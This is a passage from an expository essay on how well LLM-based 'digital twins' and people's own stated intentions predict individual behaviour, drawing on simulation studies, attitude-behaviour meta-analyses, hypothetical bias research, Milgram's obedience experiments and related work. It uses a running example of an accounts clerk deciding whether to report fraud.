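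One is the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 is much newer than GPT-4.1. When Park and colleagues used the older GPT-4o, the richer record closed less of the gap in average answers and in the shape of their distribution, so the choice of model makes some difference. But Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and several other models, and none significantly outperformed GPT-4.1. Neither team ran the other's model on its own questions.

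The studies also differ in how closely each person's record relates to the questions. Park and colleagues predicted answers to the General Social Survey from other answers to the same survey and from an interview that covered many of the same parts of life. They removed duplicate questions, but the answers to about one question in ten still appeared in the interview, and the answers to about four in ten could be inferred from it. Peng and colleagues asked about topics that a personality test has little to do with, such as digital certificates for luxury goods.

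Peng and colleagues' own data support this explanation. They trained a conventional statistical model on the same records plus up to 650 participants' real answers to each new question, and the correlation between its predictions and the remaining participants' answers stayed below 0.29. The records apparently contained little that would help predict those answers. Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Twin-2K-500 survey itself. The twins captured far more of the individual differences on ten policy questions than on 29 others, although stable differences between people were about as large on both sets. Ahn and colleagues note that either the record lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it.

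The third possible explanation is the kind of outcome being predicted, since the full record helped Park and colleagues predict opinions and personality but not choices in the games. This is the cleanest comparison of the three because the participants, records and model were the same. But the games differ from the survey both in subject and in having money at stake, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

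Both sets of distortion results call for some caution. Neither team preregistered its distortion measures. Park and two co-authors founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and another co-author owns a stake in it. Park's team designed the study and collected the data before the company was founded, but made the revisions afterward.

### Whether twins capture the individual

In Twin-2K-500, the simulated twins explained only about 5% of the variation in how people deviated from the group, and the average answer was a more accurate prediction. Ahn and colleagues found the same weakness in three other datasets. The largest, SocSci210, has more than 400,000 participants from 210 experiments, and Ahn's team scored 55,751 of them. The simulations explained 1.8% of the variation in SocSci210, 4.4% in Peng's studies and 10.8% in a survey about the 2016 US election, and the average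 answer was more accurate in all three.

The small share that the twins did explain reflected real differences between individuals, since it fell from 4.4% to almost nothing when Ahn and colleagues gave each participant in Peng's studies another participant's twin. To see what the twins missed, they used the repeated answers in Twin-2K-500 to divide people's stable differences into two parts. A general tendency to answer higher or lower than others on most questions made up 6.4% of the variation. Differences on particular questions, such as liking jazz but disliking cilantro more than most people do, made up 54.8%. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendency and about a tenth of the question-specific part. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of that part.

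Predicting a specific action depends heavily on differences of that kind. The interview data behind a twin might show that the woman in accounts is conscientious, but whether she would report this sort of fraud by this sort of colleague is a much more specific question. If nobody has asked her anything similar, the twin's answer has to be based on what people like her usually say.

Fine-tuning can hide this weakness. After Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the panel's earlier answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But Ahn and colleagues found that the question-specific part it recovered had fallen by more than half, a problem that a check for variance compression alone would miss. The twins differed from one another about as much as people do, but not in the same ways. Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model improved both the spread and the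 question-specific part, closing a median of 69% of the distortion gaps, because they had trained it on other people's answers to the target questions. In SocSci210, one fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of individual variation on the studies in its training and 0.7% on new ones. The gain seems to depend on having data about the same question the forecaster wants to answer.

Di Cursi and colleagues tried to separate a model's ability to infer someone's personality from its ability to answer as that person. Giving their models more of a user's Facebook posts did not reliably reduce the errors on a personality questionnaire. When the researchers supplied the person's actual personality scores instead of the posts, GPT-4 could turn the scores into consistent answers, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism. So for GPT-4, at least some of the difficulty was in inferring personality from the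 posts. The models in that study are old, and a newer one might infer more from the same posts.

### A table of symptoms and checks

Every check below, except the comparison with a generic answerer, needs real answers from at least some of the people being simulated. Several distortions can occur together, so a simulation that passes one check still needs the others.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
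|---|---|---|
| Twins' answers vary less than people's | The model's default answer outweighs the record | Compare the spread on each question, and compare the twins with the same model given no record |
| Twins of demographically similar people answer alike | Stereotyping | See whether the full twin is closer to the person or to a twin with demographics only |
| Opinions on different subjects fit together too well | The model infers most views from ideology or group | Compare correlations between pairs of questions with those among real people |
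| Twins are more accurate for some groups | Uneven training text, or groups that answer less consistently | Score each group against its own retest |
| Errors on a topic mostly point the same way | Slant from training or the developer's instructions | Average the errors with their signs, topic by topic |
| Twins know too much or maximise earnings too often | Hyper-rationality | Use unfamiliar problems with a known best answer, and games with real payoffs |
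| Experimental effects are too large or match the textbook | Compressed variance, or published results in the training text | Run a new experiment on a small human sample first |
| The spread looks right but individual forecasts are poor | Fine-tuning that added variation in the wrong places | Correlate twins with people on each question, then shuffle the twins and see whether the correlation disappears |

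## How well people's statements forecast what they do

A digital twin that passed all of these checks would still repeat any mistake the real person makes about herself, so it can predict what she will do no better than her own statements can.

Imperfect twins face the same limit. Let r₁ be the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers, and r₂ the correlation between the people's answers and their actions. If the twins carry no information about the actions beyond what people's own answers contain, then

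corr(twin, action) = r₁ × r₂.

One of the higher published averages for r₂ is 0.53. Perfect twins would reach 0.53, and twins with the correlation of 0.197 that Peng and colleagues measured would reach about 0.10 (0.197 × 0.53). The two correlations come from different people and topics, so their product is only an illustration. Twins could also exceed it if they used something in the record that people overlook when they predict their own behaviour.

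### From Wicker's review to the meta-analyses

LaPiere's study of innkeepers was an early sign that r₂ might be low. In the next study of the question, in 1937, a researcher named Corey measured college students' attitudes to cheating at the start of a semester and then let them mark their own tests. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, a handbook chapter by Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, reports that the students' attitudes had almost no correlation with whether they cheated.

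By the late 1960s, at least 45 studies had compared people's stated attitudes with their behaviour. The psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed them in 1969 and found that the correlations were "rarely above .30, and often are near zero". Even a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation in behaviour. Wicker doubted that people have stable attitudes that guide both what they say and what they do, and many of his colleagues nearly gave up on the concept.

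Later researchers replied with meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (Kraus, 1995) pooled studies that measured attitudes before behaviour. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (Wallace, Paulson and colleagues, 2005) used a much larger set of studies to estimate the correlation between attitudes and behaviour for an action of average difficulty under average social pressure. *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) included only studies in which people formed an attitude to something new to them, so that old habits and opinions couldn't affect the result.

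Sheeran (2002) combined ten earlier meta-analyses on intentions, and *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) still starts from his average. The newest figures come from *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025), which combined six meta-analyses covering both attitudes and intentions.

The last column of the table converts each correlation, r, into the share of forecasts that would be correct if half the people acted and half said they would. That share is (1 + r) ÷ 2, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

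| Synthesis | What it pooled | Average correlation with behaviour | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraus | Attitudes, 88 studies | 0.38 | 69.0% |
| Wallace and colleagues | Attitudes, 797 studies | 0.41 | 70.5% |
| Glasman and Albarracín | New attitudes, 128 experimental conditions | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| Sheeran | Intentions, 422 studies | 0.53 | 76.5% |
| Conner and Norman | Attitudes, 426 studies | 0.30 | 65.0% |
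| Conner and Norman | Intentions, 465 studies | 0.42 | 71.0% |

Wicker was too pessimistic, but these correlations still leave much behaviour unexplained. In *Attitudes and behavior*, Schuman and Johnson (1976) had already judged the relationship strong enough to matter, but not strong enough for attitudes to serve as "mechanical substitutes for behavioral measures", which still seems right.

These averages could overstate how well statements predict actions. Kraus found higher correlations in studies where people reported their own behaviour than where researchers observed it, and someone who has said she will exercise may also be inclined to say that she did. Many of the actions are also things people do repeatedly, such as exercising or eating well. When Conner and Norman took account of past behaviour, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.22 for intentions and from 0.30 to 0.14 for attitudes.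 Much of the correlation came from people saying that they would carry on as usual, so the averages may be a poorer guide to someone like the woman in the accounts department, who has no usual way of dealing with fraud.

How well statements predict behaviour also varies widely between people. In one experiment that Ajzen and colleagues describe, students said how interested they were in several types of puzzle and then had 15 minutes to play with whichever they liked. The correlation between interest and play was just over 0.5 among students who had already tried the puzzles, and about 0.2 among those who had only read a description. In another, researchers asked students about a proposed graduation exam and then invited them to sign or distribute a petition against it. Attitudes predicted these actions much better among the third of students whom the exam would affect most (0.60 to 0.74)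 than among the third it would affect least (0.24 to 0.42). Glasman and Albarracín found more generally that attitudes predict behaviour best when they are stable and come easily to mind. An accounts clerk who has dealt with an irregular invoice before is therefore easier to predict from what they say than one who is considering the matter for the first time in an interview.

None of this shows that intentions cause actions. Webb and Sheeran (2006) tested whether they do in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, which pooled 47 experiments where a randomly assigned treatment had strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If a training course made employees more willing to say they would report fraud, their company should expect a change in reporting only about half as large, measured in standard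 deviations.

### Matching the statement to the action

Most of the studies that discouraged Wicker used a broad attitude to predict one narrow action. For instance, researchers measured white students' general attitudes to Black Americans and then recorded whether the students would sign a petition about library hours after watching a Black person sign it. Ajzen and Fishbein argued that such studies were bound to fail. They held that a statement predicts an action well when it specifies the same target, act, context and time as the action. Their own review, *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977), found strong relations only where the attitude and the action shared at least the target and the act.

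"Fraud is wrong" is a poor match for the clerk's decision about whether to report a falsified invoice, because it names only a target. Someone can believe it and respond to a fraud by confronting the culprit, resigning or looking away. A good match would be "If I found that a colleague in my department had falsified an invoice, I would tell the compliance office within a month." This specifies the invoice, the report, the department and the deadline, so she has much less room to act differently without contradicting herself.

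The most direct evidence comes from eight studies in Kraus's collection that compared the two kinds of statement and held everything else constant. Attitudes to the specific action had a correlation of 0.54 with that action, while general attitudes had a correlation of 0.13. Under the assumptions behind the table above, these correspond to 77% and 56.5% correct forecasts.

A mismatch between what researchers ask about and the behaviour they record can be hard to spot. Ajzen and colleagues cite a study in which people gave their attitude to exercising for at least 20 minutes, three times a week, for the next fortnight. Two weeks later the researchers asked whether they had done so, and the correlation between attitude and reported behaviour was 0.53. In another study, managers on an exercise programme said how much they intended to exercise over the next 12 months, and the researchers recorded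 how often they did one particular exercise, such as climbing stairs, over five months. The correlation was 0.21, although both measures were about exercise.

General attitudes predict general patterns of behaviour better than they predict single acts. Fishbein and Ajzen asked people about 100 religious behaviours. Attitudes to religion were mostly poor predictors of any single behaviour, but correlated at between 0.61 and 0.71 with the total. Similarly, a clerk's dislike of dishonesty may help predict how she conducts herself over ten years at a company, but it is little help in predicting what she does on a particular day.

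Asking a digital twin about a specific decision doesn't help if its record contains only the person's general attitude. A researcher who knows which decision matters should apply Ajzen and Fishbein's principle in the interview, by asking the real person about that decision.

How well people's answers predict their behaviour also depends on what they are asked. Conner and Norman report that how pleasant or unpleasant people expected an action to be correlated with behaviour at 0.30, compared with 0.19 for how beneficial or harmful they thought it was. An interviewer might therefore predict the clerk's behaviour better by asking how she would feel walking into the compliance office than by asking whether employees ought to report fraud.

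Statements also predict behaviour less well as time passes. In research on condom use, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 after a month and only 0.12 after a year. Ajzen and colleagues also cite a review of many kinds of behaviour in which the correlation fell more slowly, from 0.65 within a day to 0.40 after a year or more. The decline seems to depend on whether people's intentions change. Researchers asked students twice, five weeks apart, how much they intended to study over the winter vacation. Intentions correlated with later studying at 0.58 among students who had barely changed their minds, but at only 0.08 among those who had changed them. Asking the same question twice is therefore an easy way to find out whose answers a forecaster can use.

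### People who meant to act and did not

People may fail to do what they said they would, or do something they said they wouldn't. Sheeran found that most of the gap between intentions and behavior came from people who intended to act and didn't, whom psychologists call inclined abstainers. According to Ajzen and colleagues, people who don't intend to use condoms, attend a cancer screening or exercise rarely do, but 26% to 57% of people who intend to do these things don't follow through.

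An older study by Linn found a similar pattern. In the 1960s he asked white female students whether they would release photographs of themselves with a Black man for use in improving race relations. Later he gave them real release forms to sign. Nearly all the women who had said they were unwilling signed very few, but only about half of those who had said they were very willing kept their word. According to Kruglanski et al., 59% of Linn's participants acted differently from what they had said.

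The asymmetry makes sense, because a person can usually carry out a "no" by doing nothing, whereas many things can stop them from carrying out a "yes". Some people forget. Prestwich et al. (2015), in *Implementation Intentions*, cite a study of women who had intended to examine their breasts for signs of cancer but hadn't done it, 70% of whom said they had forgotten. In an experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of healthy young participants forgot an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24% did when they had to divide their attention. People also miss the moment, put the task off, fail to prepare for it, or have second thoughts when the time comes. The clerk would be unlikely to forget a fraud, but she would have to copy the invoices and find out whom to tell, and at each step she could decide to wait another week.

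Donald Campbell argued instead, in 1963, that saying yes and acting are two tests of the same disposition, and that acting is the harder one. Someone with a strong disposition does both, someone with none does neither, and someone in the middle only says yes. On this view, inclined abstainers, who say yes but don't act, aren't inconsistent, and a forecaster could identify them in advance by measuring how strong their attitudes are.

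Ajzen, Brown and Carvajal tested Campbell's prediction in 2004 by asking people to contribute to a scholarship fund, first hypothetically and then with real money. Contrary to the prediction, people who agreed hypothetically but declined when the money was real had attitudes to contributing just as favourable as those of people who agreed both times. Sheeran found much the same in data on exercise. Campbell's idea has worked better for environmental behaviour, where researchers ranked 50 actions by difficulty and predicted fairly well which of them a given person would take. Still, the scholarship result suggests that longer interviews may not close the gap between what people say and what they do, since measuring attitudes did not distinguish the people who would back out from those who would contribute.

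A plan might be one sign that distinguishes them. When researchers prompt people to decide when, where and how they will do something, many more of them do it. Across 94 samples, the average effect on reaching the goal was 0.65 standard deviations. The researchers were trying to change behaviour rather than predict it, so their results don't prove that people who already have a plan are more reliable. But an interviewer could reasonably ask the clerk whom she would tell, and trust her "yes" somewhat less if she had no idea.

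### Hypothetical bias

Economists study the same gap with money. Governments often want to know what people would pay for something with no market price, such as a cleaner river, and the usual method is to ask them. Hypothetical bias is the amount by which people overstate what they would pay when nobody will charge them.

Estimates of how much people overstate what they would pay differ a good deal. List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, pooled 29 experimental studies and found that people overstate by a factor of about 3. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, drew 83 comparisons from 28 studies, and in the median comparison the hypothetical amount was 1.35 times the real one. A survey respondent who offers $100 would actually pay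 about $33 by the first estimate and about $74 by the second.

Much of the disagreement is about how to summarise a lopsided set of results. Suppose five studies find ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.5 and 9. The median is 1.35, but the one extreme study raises the mean to 2.83. Murphy and colleagues found ratios with this kind of long tail. They also used a stricter comparison, accepting only studies that had used the same procedure for the hypothetical and the real payment. The median is the better guide to a typical study, but a forecaster who can't tell whether her own study is typical should allow for a much higher ratio.

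Researchers have three main ways of reducing the bias. They can warn people before they answer that respondents tend to overstate, which is called cheap talk. They can ask people afterwards how sure they are, and count a yes only if the person is confident. Or they can persuade people that the survey will influence a real decision, so that their answers have consequences. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) returned to the subject with a much larger collection of studies, and its results support these techniques, although the effect of cheap talk has varied between experiments. Counting only confident answers is the easiest technique to apply outside economics, and Oelrich applied it to fraud.

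Researchers who want to improve a twin with one of these techniques should use it when they interview the real person. Warning the twin about overstatement might change its answers, but researchers would need data on real payments to know whether the change was the right size.

### Forecasting oneself and forecasting others

People predict each other's behavior much more realistically than their own. *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) starts from the common finding that people think they are kinder and more generous than their peers. That could mean they are too cynical about others or too charitable about themselves. To find out which, Epley and Dunning compared people's predictions about themselves and about others with what people did.

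*The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) describes two studies in which students predicted their peers' behavior more accurately than their own. Before a charity drive for the American Cancer Society, 83% of students predicted that they would buy a daffodil, and they expected 56% of their peers to buy one. In fact, 43% did. In a laboratory game where players could cooperate with a partner or betray them, 84% said they would cooperate, and they expected 64% of others to. The actual rate was 61%.

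People who overestimate their own generosity might still know better than anyone else whether they are more generous than the next person. Correlating predictions with behavior across people tests this. In one of Dunning's voting studies, people's predictions of whether they would vote correlated at 0.51 with whether they did. Predictions by strangers who had read five pieces of information about a person's view of the election correlated at 0.48, so people had little advantage over strangers in predicting their own behavior, at least for voting.

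Dunning's explanation is that people know how much circumstances influence others but exempt themselves. He and a colleague described to students a scene in which a research assistant spills a box of jigsaw pieces. The students said they would be about 90% likely to help, whether they were alone or in a group of three, but they expected being in a group to lower other people's rate of helping from 72% to 50%. When the researchers staged the scene, the actual rate fell from 50% to 23%. The students had overestimated how often others would help, but they were nearly right about the size of the drop.

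This is especially a problem for digital twins, because they answer in the first person. A twin that copies the clerk faithfully will also copy her belief that her manager's friendship with the culprit would make no difference to her. A researcher could instead give a language model the same record and ask it to predict, as an outsider, what she will do. Dunning's findings about strangers suggest that even a short record might be enough for the model to match the accuracy of her own forecast. The model could at least use what it has learned about how people generally behave, which the instruction to answer as her discourages.

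The size of the error also depends on who is predicting. At a summer school on Mallorca, researchers asked children how many sweets they would give away to other children, and a week later asked them to give the sweets away. Children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave far fewer than they had predicted. Those from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave about as many as they had predicted, so a correction that works in one country may be wrong in another.

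### Voters and the public record

Elections offer an unusually good test because US authorities record who voted, though not for whom. In *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, Rogers and Aida (2013) matched 29,403 interviews from three elections to these records. As expected, many people who said they would vote didn't. But between 29% and 56% of those who said they would not vote, depending on the survey, voted anyway.

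This is the opposite of health research, where a "no" is nearly always reliable. Rogers and Aida suggest several reasons. Some people may say they won't vote in order to end the call, and in the 2008 surveys that answer did end it. Others may say it to express disgust with politics. And between the interview and election day, campaigns and friends work hard to get people to the polls, while nobody does the same for people who have decided to skip a cancer screening. A forecaster should therefore consider what will influence a person after she has spoken, and in which direction.

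Black, younger and non-partisan respondents were more likely to say they would vote and then not vote. A pollster who relied on these statements would have predicted an electorate much like the non-voters, but the actual electorate was older, whiter and more partisan. Past voting predicted turnout better than people's own forecasts did.

Campaign callers could partly predict who would keep their word about voting. Rogers reports in *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote* that, among 4,463 citizens who said they would vote, those the callers rated as certain to vote were twice as likely to do so as those rated unlikely. A second study traced the callers' success to nonverbal signs of uncertainty and deception, which over the telephone means how people spoke. A written transcript loses most of that. If two clerks both say "yes, I'd report it", one at once and the other after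 a long pause, a twin that reads only the words will treat them alike.

### Correcting a forecast for the gap

A forecaster who knows how often people keep their word can allow for it. Let q be the share of people who say yes. Then the share who will act is

P(act) = q × P(act | yes) + (1 − q) × P(act | no).

Suppose 80% of employees say they would report a fraud, and 60% of those who say yes and 10% of those who say no actually do. The forecast for the group is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50, or 50%, well below the 80% who said they would. The forecast for an individual is 60% if they said yes and 10% if they said no.

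These rates are invented, but they imply a correlation of 0.40 between what people say and what they do, which is close to Conner and Norman's 0.42 for intentions. Taking people literally, by treating every yes as certain and every no as impossible, gives a Brier score of 0.34. Ignoring what people say and giving everyone 50% scores 0.25, which is better. The corrected forecasts of 60% and 10% score 0.21, so in this example people's statements improve on the 50% forecast only after the correction.

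Studies have measured some of the rates in the formula. Replacing the 10% with Rogers and Aida's range for people who said they wouldn't vote raises the group forecast to between 54% and 59%. Replacing the 60% with the range from health research, where 43% to 74% of people who intended to act did so, puts the forecast between 36% and 61%. In Epley and Dunning's daffodil study, 83% said they would buy a daffodil and 43% did, so between 31% and 52% of those who said yes bought one, depending on how many of the others did too. The rates evidently vary too much from one action to another to reuse them without good reason.

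When a twin answers for a person, the forecast also has to correct for the twin's errors. Suppose 60% of people who say yes go on to act, as do 10% of those who say no. If 90% of the people whose twins say yes would say yes themselves, the forecast after a twin's yes is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 55%.

For fraud the rates are unknown, but a rough estimate can start from the reporting rate of about 42% in Oelrich's study. If 80% of people say they would report, and the correlation of 0.42 for intentions holds here too, then the clerk's "yes" raises the forecast from 42% to

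0.42 + 0.42 × √(0.42 × 0.58) × √(0.2 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 52%.

Her answer adds only ten points because nearly everyone gives it. A "no" would be much more informative. Even 52% may be too high, since Wallace and colleagues found that attitudes predict behaviour less well when an action is difficult and social pressure is strong.

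## What people do under pressure, and whether rehearsal predicts it

The accounts clerk may find the falsified invoices an hour before the books close, with her manager at her desk telling her to let it go. Pressure here means anything that affects people when they decide but is absent when they predict what they will do. It can come from authority, fear, money, lack of time, an audience, or the knowledge that someone will really be hurt. Almost none of these pressures are present in an interview in a quiet room.

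Researchers who study pressure usually ask one group what they would do and stage the event for another, because asking people beforehand would give it away. Comparing the groups shows how badly people misjudge themselves on average, but rarely whether those who predict that they would resist are more likely to do so. That second question matters more for predicting what one person will do.

### Orders to hurt someone

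In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale that they were helping with a study of memory. Each volunteer read word pairs to a man in another room and was told to shock him after every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time, from 15 volts to 450. The man was an accomplice and received no shocks. If a volunteer balked, the experimenter had four replies, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on."

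For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963), 14 psychology students read a detailed description of the procedure and estimated how many of 100 Americans would continue to the highest shock level. Their estimates ranged from 0 to 3, with a mean of 1.2. Of the 40 men Milgram tested, 26 continued to the highest level. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, when the man in the other room began to pound on the wall.

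Experts did no better. Milgram reports in *The Perils of Obedience* that psychiatrists expected about one person in a thousand to give the highest shock in a version where the victim shouts and demands to be released at 150 volts, but 25 of 40 did. Predicting a 0.1% chance for each person would have produced a Brier score of 0.62, far worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% every time. Milgram also asked 110 people what they themselves would do, and all of them expected to disobey at some point. According to the Open University, members of the public thought people would stop at about 140 volts, but the average was 368.

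Dunning's students predicted other people's behaviour fairly well, but outsiders failed to predict how Milgram's participants would behave. People had plenty of experience of charity drives and elections, but probably none of a scientist calmly insisting that they hurt a stranger. Milgram suggested that a written description might not convey the situation, yet observers who watched through a one-way mirror also kept underestimating how far people would go.

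The forecasters seem to have been right about what people wanted to do. When Milgram let volunteers choose the shock level themselves, they averaged between the third and fourth of the 30 switches. An interview about their values would have predicted that choice well. In variations that changed the pressure, 40% of volunteers gave the highest shock when the victim sat in the same room, and 30% did when they had to hold his hand on a metal plate. Most people also refused when two other participants refused first. A forecaster might therefore learn more by finding out whether a colleague would back the clerk than by spending another hour asking the clerk about her principles.

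### Did Milgram's volunteers believe in the shocks?

If the volunteers saw through the deception, their obedience is weak evidence of what they would do to a real victim. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2019) reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, using data from 656 questionnaires. In 18 of 23 variations, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than people who had doubts. Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims*, quotes Perry as saying that believers were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter. Across all the variations, 56% of participants defied the experimenter.

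Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024), in *True believers*, argue that disbelief in the shocks cannot easily explain what Milgram's participants did or later reported. In a Scientific American article, *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, they add that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. They also ask why people would sweat and tremble over shocks they knew to be fake. The two teams may disagree partly because they draw the line between belief and doubt in different places.

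The questionnaires are weak evidence for either side, because participants filled them in after learning that the shocks were fake. By then, someone who had gone to 450 volts had a good reason to remember doubting that the shocks were real. Milgram had asked his first 40 volunteers to rate how painful the last shocks were, apparently before he told them the truth. Their mean rating was 13.42 on a 14-point scale.

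The original forecasts were badly wrong, whatever the true size of the effect. Even if only one in ten of the participants who believed the shocks were real had obeyed, that would be a hundred times the rate the psychiatrists predicted.

Ethical rules now prevent a full repetition of Milgram's experiment. Jerry Burger ran a partial one in 2006 with carefully screened participants. He stopped each session at 150 volts because most of Milgram's volunteers who passed that point had gone to the end. In Burger's study 70% were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in the matching version of Milgram's. *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times*, in Scientific American, describes Burger's rate as "only slightly lower". The comparison tests obedience only up to 150 volts and relies on Milgram's data for what people do beyond that.

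Milgram himself predicted, in a television interview quoted by Blass (1999), that any medium-sized American town could supply enough staff for a system of Nazi death camps. But his volunteers had spent less than an hour in a respected university with a scientist who assured them that the shocks would do no permanent damage. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) describes a rival explanation called engaged followership, in which people do harm because they think it serves a good cause, in this case science. If that is correct, people who obeyed in the laboratory would do the same elsewhere only for a cause they believed in.

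### Fear, and what people feel instead

Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, asked 197 women to imagine a job interview in which a 32-year-old man asks whether they have a boyfriend, whether people find them desirable, and whether women should wear bras to work. They then advertised a research job and had male interviewers ask 25 applicants the same three questions, mixed in with ordinary questions about research. Another 25 applicants heard odd but harmless questions instead.

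| Response | Women who imagined it | Women who experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to answer at least one question | 68% | 0% |
| Left the interview | 16% | 0% |
| Reported the interviewer | 6% | 0% |
| Answered without objecting | 32% | 52% |
| Asked why he wanted to know, but answered | 15% | 36% |

Most of the applicants who asked why waited until the interviewer invited questions at the end. If the true refusal rate were 68%, the chance that none of 25 women would refuse would be less than one in a trillion. With so few applicants, though, the true rate could still be as high as about 11%. The applicants were somewhat older on average and had chosen to apply for a job, but those differences can hardly explain such a large gap.

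The instructions had told the first group to write what they thought they would do, not what they thought they should do. This evidently didn't help, presumably because the women already believed their answers. Those who imagined the interview expected to feel angry more often than afraid (27% versus 2%), whereas more of the real applicants reported some fear (40%) than anger (16%). The two groups described their feelings in different formats, so these percentages are only roughly comparable. Among the real applicants, those who were more afraid confronted the interviewer less (a correlation of −0.40), while anger made almost no difference (0.05).

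A twin of the clerk would probably make the same mistake, because her record might show that fraud makes her furious but not how frightened she will be of her manager.

The harassed applicants felt something they had not foreseen, but people can also feel less of an emotion than they foresaw, so adding fear to every forecast would be too simple. *Mispredicting Affective and Behavioral Responses to Racism* (Kawakami, Dunn and colleagues, 2009) describes a staged scene in which a Black actor bumped a white actor's knee on his way out of a room, and the white actor then made a racist remark. Afterwards the participants, none of whom were Black, chose one of the two men as a partner for a task. Among people who only read about the scene or watched it on video, 17% expected to choose the white man, but 63% of those who had been in the room chose him. Those in the room were also much less upset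 than the forecasters expected to be.

### Time, money and real harm

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) tested how hurry affects people whose words and values should have favoured helping. They sent 40 theology students to another building to give a talk, and on the way each student passed a man slumped and coughing in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. Some of the students were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, but they were not significantly more likely to help. Other people, asked by Pietromonaco and Nisbett (1982) to predict behaviour in a similar case, expected hurry to have almost no effect.

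Money can have a similar influence. In *What We Say and What We Do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) had people choose between keeping money and sparing someone else painful electric shocks. People facing the real choice kept more money than answers to a hypothetical version implied. In a second study, the researchers added details to the hypothetical version, such as how much money was at stake and what would happen to the other person. The more detail people had, the closer their answers came to the real choices. An interviewer could apply this to the clerk by naming the manager, the culprit and the job she might lose.

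Real stakes don't always make people behave worse than they predicted. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, put participants in front of a machine that was apparently about to shock five mice. They had 20 seconds to press a button that would send the shock to one other mouse instead. No mouse received a shock. 84% of participants pressed the button, while 66% of a separate group who only read about the situation said they would.

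Bostyn and colleagues also compared what the same people said and did. The participants who faced the mice had answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas about sacrificing one individual to save several. Those answers did not predict who would press the button, though they did predict how people felt about the decision. Predicting the choice was difficult because the dilemmas described situations very different from the one with the mice, and because 84% pressed the button, which left little variation to predict. A question about five mice and an electric shock might have predicted their choices better, in line with Ajzen and Fishbein's principle that a statement should match the action.

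All the harassed applicants answered every question, so no fact about an individual applicant could have helped predict a refusal. When pressure makes nearly everyone act alike, a forecaster needs to know about the pressure and can almost ignore the person. A person's record is useful when the pressure is moderate and people respond to it differently.

### Promises on television

The British game show *Golden Balls* recorded what hundreds of people said just before a decision that could cost them thousands of pounds. At the end of each episode, two contestants secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. Before choosing, they talked in front of a studio audience, and most assured each other that they would split.

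*Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) found that 53% of contestants split, with an average of more than $20,000 at stake. Contestants who explicitly promised to split were more likely to do so than those who didn't. The same person made the promise and the choice, only moments apart, which makes this a better test than most of the laboratory studies of whether an individual's words predict their actions.

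*Malleable Lies* (Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2019) classified contestants' statements as explicit or implicit, and as unconditional or conditional. "I will split" is explicit and unconditional. "I'll split if you do" is conditional, and "I'd like us both to go home with something" is implicit because it doesn't mention the choice. Contestants who made conditional or implicit statements were less likely to split. The paper's explanation is that people dislike lying outright, so those who plan to steal prefer words they can later defend as true.

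Most research on intentions reduces such answers to a yes or a number, but a transcript preserves the wording. If the clerk says "I would want to be sure first" or "somebody ought to say something", a forecaster should give that less weight than "I would report it". The comparison with the contestants is limited, because they had a reason to mislead each other, while the clerk may only be thinking carefully. A language model can look for these differences in wording in a long interview, but a researcher would have to check whether they predict people's later actions before relying on them.

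### Reciting a rule and following it

In a rehearsal, a person practises a response instead of only predicting it. Research on gun safety shows that the kind of practice matters a great deal. American programmes teach young children that if they find a gun, they should leave it alone, get away from it and tell an adult.

*An Evaluation of Two Procedures for Training Skills to Prevent Gun Play in Children* (Himle, Miltenberger and colleagues, 2004) compared two ways of teaching children aged four and five what to do if they find a gun. Of the 31 children in the study, some went through the Eddie Eagle programme, which relies mainly on telling children the rule. Others had behavioural skills training, in which an instructor demonstrates the response and the child practises it and receives corrections. To test what the children had learned, the researchers asked them what to do, had them act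 it out in front of an adult, and finally left each child alone where he or she would find a real but disabled gun, while a hidden observer watched.

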